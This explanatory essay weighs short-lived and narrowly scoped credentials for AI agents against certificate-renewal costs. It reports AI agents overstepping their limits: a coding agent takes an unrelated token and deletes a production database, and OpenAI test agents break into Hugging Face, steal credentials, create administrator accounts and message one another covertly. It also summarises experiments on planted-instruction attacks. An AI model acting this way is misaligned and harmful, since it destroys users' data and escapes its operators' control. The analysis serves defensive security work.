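The best-documented case of a coding agent with a broad token happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

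The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production storage. According to Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the data from its own off-site copies.

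The Verge warns in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account, so the agent's explanation of its motives is weak evidence. The evidence for the deletion itself is Crane's first-hand report.

The agent was authorized to use the test environment, but nobody had issued it this token for its task. It took the token from a file, as a thief would. The published accounts don't give the token's age, but a domain token that expired after an hour would very probably have stopped working before the agent found it. A token limited to domains would have been harmless at any age. Nine seconds was too little time to revoke the token, but a confirmation step at Railway might have stopped the call.

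### The credentials in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in cybersecurity tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

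OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for an internal store of software packages. In May, agents used it to leave messages for one another in the store, which required no security flaw because the credential allowed them to write files. On 26 June, other agents used the same credential and a flaw in the store's software to obtain an administrator token. They created one administrator account 13 minutes later and another after 22 minutes. A 15-minute limit on that token would not have prevented the first account.

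OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads. After the tests resumed on 7 July, the agents found a different flaw, reached the internet and collected other people's credentials.

| Credential | Where the agents got it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | A public dataset | Publishing files on the site as those users |
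| Secrets of a production server | A flaw in how Hugging Face processed datasets | Access to some private data and cloud storage |
| Temporary credentials of one server | The compromised server | Reading details of that server and the program on it |
| Shared connector credential | Hugging Face's stored secrets | Administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers) |
| Signing key | Hugging Face's stored secrets | Making new, valid tokens |

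Old, broad credentials gave the agents much of their access. The 14 user tokens were in a public dataset and still worked; expiry would have made them useless. The agents might still have found another way to publish the dataset they used for the break-in, since anyone can open an account on the site.

Short lifetimes gave much less protection once the agents controlled Hugging Face's servers. Software that the agents left on each server sent them that server's temporary credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the signing key let the agents make their own short-lived tokens, so they no longer needed to steal them. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one program to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

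Scope had clearer effects. When one agent tried to use a server's temporary credentials to list other parts of the cluster and read its secrets, the system refused. But the connector credential had administrator rights because of a setup error, so a single theft gave access to several clusters. The agents also used leaked credentials elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports four accounts on four services, and two of the accounts gave read-only access.

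Even read-only access can be powerful, because an agent that can read a company's stored secrets can do whatever those secrets allow. In *Every credential was a read*, Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, retraced the escalation and counted 12 steps. In ten of them the agents read something, and in the other two they made tokens from what they had read.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and it had already done so for two that OpenAI found on 20 July. OpenAI's revocation was less complete. Revoking individual tokens doesn't stop someone who has the signing key from making new ones. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to make a new administrator token for the package store.

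### What narrower permissions did in experiments

Several research groups have tested whether agents with fewer permissions do less harm when an attacker plants instructions. They restricted which tools an agent could use, or what it could do with them, which has the same effect as a narrower token.

The most informative test is by Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. They took tools away from agents in simulated workplaces, which reset after every attempt, and recorded whether the agents still finished their tasks. From these results they trained a model to predict which tools each kind of task needs. They then grouped the tasks into about seven roles and gave each role an average of about ten tools instead of 46.

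In one example, agents had to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. They used a command-line terminal in 31% of their attempts, so a record of past use would suggest they needed it. Without the terminal, they still finished by reading the logs through a file tool, but without the file tool, their success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Companies that set permissions from records of past use could be leaving agents with dangerous tools they don't need.

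They compared their roles with unrestricted access and with *Progent* (2025), a system that checks each tool call against written policies.

| Permissions | Attacks that led to a high-risk action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 58.2% | 79.4% |
| Progent's policies | 20.5% | 76.3% |
| PRISM's roles | 6.1% | 78.2% |

The attack figures cover 486 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions. The completion figures cover 325 tasks from AgentDojo and two other benchmarks. Narrowing the roles reduced the number of completed tasks by about 12 in every 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Users also had to confirm extra permissions in 6.8% of sessions. Most of the 6.1% of attacks that still succeeded were on tasks that needed permission to change something, and removing tools can't prevent those attacks.

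These numbers probably overstate the benefit for current agents. Luo and colleagues used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and wrote the policies for Progent themselves. They also warn that their simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so a set of tools that was enough in the test may be too small in practice.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Progent or the paper's own system. Under attack, the two systems completed similar shares of tasks, about 59% in banking and 87% to 88% in office work. Progent may have done better here than in Luo and colleagues' test, where the figure was 20.5%, because its policies were better. The two tests also count different things, since an agent can take a high-risk action without achieving the attacker's whole goal.

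With newer models, there may be little misuse left to prevent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. A gateway with a strict list of permitted actions blocked seven calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf. But when there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. For those models on that test, the gateway did more harm than good. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a low rate of successful attacks, which would still be useful to an attacker who can try thousands of times.

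All of these tests used agents with a defined list of tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that an agent that operates a web browser or a phone often doesn't have one. If it clicks through a website as the logged-in user, there is no separate deletion tool to remove, so the limits have to come from the user's account or the website.

None of these experiments varied how long a credential lasts. A researcher could test this by planting the same instructions for agents with five-minute, one-hour and one-day tokens, then counting the harmful actions each agent took before and after its original task ended. Until then, claims about how credential lifetime affects hijacked agents rest on argument and a few incidents.

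### Do short lifetimes matter if the agent is hijacked?

There is a case that short lifetimes are nearly irrelevant to this kind of misuse, because agents can do damage quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and OpenAI's agents created a permanent administrator account within 13 minutes, so a lifetime short enough to interfere would also interrupt most useful work. An agent can also usually renew its token. Even an issuer that renews tokens only for open tasks will approve a hijacked agent, because its task is still open.

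Short-lived credentials can limit the harm an attack does in later tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes attacks in which planted instructions persist and affect later tasks. If the agent's access ends with each task, those instructions have only the permissions of the next task. The survey also describes tokens that remain valid after the user's consent has lapsed, and reports that almost none of the research it reviewed deals with retiring them.

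Forcing a decision at each renewal can also limit long-running misuse. In the support example, an agent that renews automatically deletes every record in seven hours, while one whose access ends after 15 minutes deletes at most 1,800, or 3.6% of them. To get this benefit, the issuer has to check more than whether the task is open. If it compared the agent's log with the task, it would find up to 1,800 deletions where it expected no more than 20.

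I think the first position is right about the credential an agent is using, but the second is right about other credentials the agent might find. Narrow scope, rate limits and reversible actions limit what a hijacked or mistaken agent can do with its own token. Short lifetimes mainly reduce how many other working credentials it can find, and in both incidents the agents did serious damage with credentials that nobody had issued to them. This protection fails if the agent can create lasting access for itself. When OpenAI cleaned up its package store on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and those accounts did not depend on the lifetime of the token used to create them.

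## What short lifetimes cost to operate

Replacing forgotten keys with credentials that expire leaves less for a thief or a stray agent to find, but the credentials have to be renewed. The main burden of long-lived keys is changing them by hand, whereas software renews short-lived credentials, and a company has to build that software and notice when it breaks. The company also depends more on the issuing service, because an agent whose token has expired can't work until the service issues a new one.

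### Changing a key by hand

To rotate an API key, an engineer creates a new key, gives it to every program that uses the old one, checks that they still work and disables the old key. Creating the key takes a minute, but finding the programs can take much longer. If the engineer misses a monthly billing job, it may fail weeks later. Help Net Security notes that teams need to know which applications depend on a leaked credential before they replace it, and that a fix that waits in a ticket queue for a weekly change window comes too late. A weekly window alone adds three and a half days on average, while thieves use keys from public GitHub within minutes.

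Often nobody knows who owns a key. In an interview published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, security engineer Shilpi Mittal describes an audit at a multinational company. The audit found API keys that developers had pasted into build settings for a test and never removed, and other credentials with "no obvious ownership". An engineer who can't find a key's owner has good reason to leave the key alone, since disabling it might stop something important.

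Storing keys centrally helps, but it creates problems of its own. Mittal's company had a central vault that needed constant patching and manual tests of its backup systems, and each business unit needed its own copy. Developers found its approval process so slow that they worked around it. In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management*, McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, says that companies end up with several vaults and can't be sure they have replaced a key in all of them.

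Good measurements of the hours spent changing credentials are hard to find, but Cloudflare's oversight in 2023 shows that careful people can make mistakes when they have thousands to change.

### The move to 47-day web certificates

Web certificates are a well-documented case of an industry shortening credential lifetimes. A TLS certificate is a file that a website presents to prove its identity and set up an encrypted connection. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and browsers warn users when a certificate has expired. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, used to allow lifetimes of up to 398 days. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

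CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records the vote and the reasons. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. The proposal gave six reasons:

- A certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and they become less reliable with time.
- A domain can change hands while the previous owner still has a valid certificate for it.
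- Certificate authorities sometimes issue certificates wrongly, and a shorter lifetime limits how long the mistake lasts.
- Frequent renewal encourages automation.
- Browsers can't rely on revocation checks, which are slow and often fail.
- The web can replace a weak encryption method faster if old certificates disappear quickly.

The Forum's rules require authorities to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, so in principle every website should already be able to replace its certificate within a day.

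Some members wanted stronger evidence. In the CA/Browser Forum (2025) minutes from February, Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the change, agreed that evidence of widespread attacks would help persuade people, but said that by then it would be too late. Another member asked the group to consider alternatives. According to Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, which abstained, called 47 days too drastic and warned that some sites might go back to unencrypted connections. In *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days*, Feisty Duck expects companies to have to replace or work around old equipment that can't renew certificates automatically. It also reports that the public logs in which authorities record new certificates were already struggling with the load.

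Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, explained that he had raised the limit on certificate lifetimes from 45 to 47 days to leave a small margin for authorities that issue 45-day certificates. The number does not come from a measurement of risk. Wilson told the CA/Browser Forum that every reduction brings the same kind of benefit to a larger share of certificates, so no number marks a threshold. A site that renews its 45-day certificates after two thirds of their lifetime does so every 30 days.

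Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, has used a default certificate lifetime of 90 days since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that this was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. Let's Encrypt now also offers optional 45-day and six-day certificates. It plans to shorten the default to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

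It will also check more often that a site controls its domain. Today it can issue new certificates for 30 days after one check, and by 2028 that period will shrink to seven hours. Without this change, a site could keep renewing its certificates based on an old check, much as an agent's software can renew a one-hour token for weeks after one approval.

#### Renewals for 1,000 certificates

More than half of the firms in a survey by the certificate authority DigiCert manage at least 1,000 certificates, according to *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026). The table divides 365 days by the time between renewals.

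| Lifetime | Renewals a year, on the last day | Renewals a year, after two thirds of the lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days (limit until March 2026) | 917 | 1,376 |
| 200 days (limit since March 2026) | 1,825 | 2,738 |
| 100 days (limit from March 2027) | 3,650 | 5,475 |
| 90 days (Let's Encrypt's default) | 4,056 | 6,083 |
| 47 days (limit from March 2029) | 7,766 | 11,649 |
| 45 days (Let's Encrypt, optional) | 8,111 | 12,167 |
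| 6 days (Let's Encrypt, optional) | 60,833 | 91,250 |

If each renewal took half an hour by hand (an invented figure), renewing 1,000 certificates would take about 460 hours a year with 398-day lifetimes and almost 3,900 hours, more than two full-time jobs, with 47-day lifetimes. Renewing six-day certificates by hand would be impractical. Certbot, the renewal program from the digital rights group EFF, replaces them when half their lifetime is left, so each would be renewed every three days, for a total of about 122,000 renewals a year.

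Frequent renewal is little trouble for software as long as the schedule is right. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026) advises administrators to check their scripts for fixed values such as 83, 80 and 60 days. A script that renews on day 80 replaces a 90-day certificate ten days before it expires, but it would leave a site with a 64-day certificate without a valid one for 16 days.

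### Outages from expired certificates

The table lists six outages, three of them since the 200-day limit began. Ericsson gave the cause of the 2018 failure, and Elon Musk gave the cause of the 2023 failure. The details for Microsoft Teams come from *Famous SSL Certificate Expiry Disasters*, a page by a company that sells certificate monitoring.

| Outage | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| O2's mobile data in the UK, December 2018 | About a day | Expired certificate in Ericsson's network software |
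| Microsoft Teams, February 2020 | About 3 hours | Microsoft forgot to renew an authentication certificate |
| Starlink's satellite internet, April 2023 | Several hours | Expired certificate at a ground station |
| ImprovMX's outgoing mail, May 2026 | About 6 hours | Automatic renewal had failed silently for weeks |
| MIT xPRO's course site, June 2026 | About 1 hour | Automatic renewal had failed 30 days earlier |
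| Lucidworks' search platform, July 2026 | About 1.5 hours | Manual renewal missed, and warnings did not arrive |

None of the three 2026 outages involved the new limit directly, but they show how renewal fails. In *Post Mortem*, Tse (2026) explains that his email company, ImprovMX, made a mistake in April while manually rotating the credential that its software used to renew another credential automatically. Every renewal after that failed, the outside monitoring service sent no warning, and Tse learned of the outage from a departing customer's comments.

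At MIT xPRO, a site for professional courses, the software tried to renew a 90-day certificate with 30 days left, but the renewal failed. *MIX XPro Outage #7* (Patti, 2026) traces the failure to a missing condition in a loop in the setup code. Thirty days was enough time to fix the problem, but nobody noticed it. Lucidworks also had a month's warning. According to *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (Lucidworks, 2026), nobody acted on the first alert, and a few days later the alerts stopped reaching the team that would have responded.

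### Do shorter lifetimes cause more outages?

If the chance that a renewal fails stays the same, cutting lifetimes from 398 to 47 days multiplies the number of failures by about 8.5. For shorter lifetimes to reduce outages, automation has to cut the chance of failure per renewal by more than that factor. That is plausible for a company that now relies on one person's calendar, but less so for one that already automates its renewals well.

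Certificate renewal is still only partly automated. Help Net Security's *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about* (2026) covers a survey of 500 senior IT and security leaders for Sectigo, a certificate authority that sells renewal software. About 61% said they automate half or fewer of their renewals, and only 4% automate more than 90%. Shorter limits on certificate lifetimes seem to be prompting some preparation. Seventy-three percent plan more automation because of them, and the share claiming a complete inventory of their public certificates rose from 28% in 2025 to 62%.

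Surveys don't establish whether shorter certificate lifetimes cause more outages. In Sectigo's survey, 61% of respondents reported a certificate outage or incident in the previous 12 months, a period mostly under the old limit on certificate lifetimes. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* cites a 2025 report by the security company CyberArk in which 72% had at least one certificate-related outage in a year. DigiCert's survey found that 34% had an outage caused by an expired certificate. The three companies asked different people different questions, so the figures don't show a trend.

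In TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day*, Sectigo's chief compliance officer predicted major internet instability that week, when the first 200-day certificates would expire. Such instability does not seem to have made headlines, but small companies' outages rarely do, so the forecast could still have been partly right.

Better data would be fairly easy to collect. Public logs record when an authority issued each certificate, and researchers could scan the same websites every day to see which present expired certificates. They could then compare each site's failures per year before and after the 200-day limit began on 15 March. Comparing certificates issued just before and just after that date would be less reliable, because the companies that rushed to get one last 398-day certificate may be the ones that renew by hand.

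Short lifetimes make broken renewal show up sooner. ImprovMX's mistake took weeks to cause an outage. With a one-hour credential, the failure would have appeared within an hour, while the person who made the change was probably still at work and could undo it. But the service would also have stopped within an hour unless someone fixed the problem first.

### When the issuer is down

An agent that uses short-lived tokens needs both the service it calls and the token issuer to be working. Suppose a coding agent gets its tokens from three separate issuers, each available 99.9% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are available at once about 99.7% of the time. At least one would be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for a single issuer.

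Agents with longer-lived tokens can keep working through some of these failures. If agents with tokens of lifetime L renew at the last moment, the share whose tokens expire during an issuer outage of length D is D/L, or all of them if L is shorter than D. For a 40-minute outage, the table compares this with renewing after two thirds of the lifetime. It assumes that agents work continuously, their tokens are of random ages, and services check tokens offline.

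| Token lifetime | Renewal at the last moment: agents that stop | Average time lost per agent | Renewal after two thirds: agents that stop | Average time lost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100% | 32.5 minutes | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 67% | 13 minutes | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 12 hours | 6% | 1 minute | 0% | 0 |

If the service that issues tokens goes down for 40 minutes, agents with 15-minute tokens all stop within 15 minutes, and early renewal barely helps. Agents with 12-hour tokens renewed after eight hours all keep running, because each token has at least four hours left. A thief who steals one of those tokens also has at least four hours to use it. To keep agents running through a 40-minute outage, a company has to issue tokens that a thief could also use for 40 minutes, unless it binds them to a key the thief doesn't have.

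A long lifetime doesn't help during an outage if a broker creates a new credential for each task. Any task that starts during the outage has to wait, even if its credential would have lasted 12 hours.

Real outages can last far longer than 40 minutes. On 31 August 2026, an authentication fault disrupted Microsoft 365. International Business Times' *Microsoft 365 Down?* reports that it began at 15:08 UTC and that Microsoft blamed a "core authentication configuration" shared by several services. Microsoft said on the morning of 2 September, about 43 hours later, that most users should no longer be affected. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Microsoft email services gradually recover after worldwide disruption*, reports that mailbox access had recovered by 1 September. ITPro's *The Microsoft 365 outage explained* lists failing prompts to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, among the effects.

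An expired certificate may have been involved in the disruption. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reproduces an error message, sent in by a reader, about an expired internal Microsoft certificate. Microsoft's public explanation was that a misconfiguration may have kept authentication components from reaching some of its servers. Both could be true, since a new certificate that never reached a server would leave the old one in place. It is unclear from these accounts whether Microsoft's login service stopped issuing tokens or other services stopped accepting them. Longer-lived tokens would help only if the login service had stopped issuing them, and even the 28-hour tokens that Microsoft allows for some services would have expired before the disruption ended.

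Certificate authorities fail too, usually with little effect on websites. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for almost two and a half hours on 8 May 2026 after finding a problem with one of its own certificates, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026). Certificates it had already issued kept working. Even a six-day certificate due for renewal that evening had three days left, whereas an agent with a one-hour token would have been without a valid token for at least 86 minutes if its token issuer had stopped for as long.

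Running copies of the issuer in several places does not always prevent this. Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025) describes a change to a third of its production machines that should have been harmless. But the change took down the machine that coordinates the databases in each region, and the databases turned out to depend on it.

### The delay on each call

There are few published measurements of how long it takes to issue a token. Dantuluri and Sundi's figure for their broker excludes the network, which usually takes most of the time. Assuming each request to an issuer takes a tenth of a second, an agent that gets a new token for each of 60 calls waits six seconds in total. If it must also prove its identity and log in to a broker each time, it waits about 18 seconds. This is small for a task that takes an hour, and far less than a person would need to approve the same calls.

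The delay can be much worse when an issuer is slow. The closest evidence comes from browsers that check whether certificates are still valid. According to the CA/Browser Forum, loading one page can require several such checks, sometimes dozens, and when the checking service does not respond, the browser waits until the check times out. An agent that needs a token for every call would have the same problem, though its software can avoid some of the wait by requesting the next token while the language model is still working.

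### How agent tokens differ from certificates

Manual renewal is the largest operating burden of shorter certificates. It mostly doesn't affect agents' tokens, because nobody renews a one-hour token by hand, but it does affect the credentials used to obtain them. For example, the private key that a GitHub app uses to request tokens still needs an owner, a list of programs that depend on it and a plan for replacing it.

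Issuer outages matter much more for tokens than for certificates, because certificates leave days to recover and tokens leave only minutes. A website can also switch certificate authorities, as Lucidworks did during its outage, but only GitHub can issue GitHub tokens. This dependence adds little risk when the issuer and the service fail together, since an agent has no use for a GitHub token while GitHub is down. A separate issuer, such as a company's own broker, adds more risk because its failure can stop agents while every service they use is working.

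Short lifetimes are more valuable for agents' bearer tokens than for website certificates, because anyone who copies a bearer token can use it. Websites send their certificates to every visitor, and a copy is useless without the private key. But revocation is also more practical for agents' tokens, which usually go to a few services that already trust the issuer. Revocation works badly on the web partly because a browser has to query an outside service that has no connection with the website.
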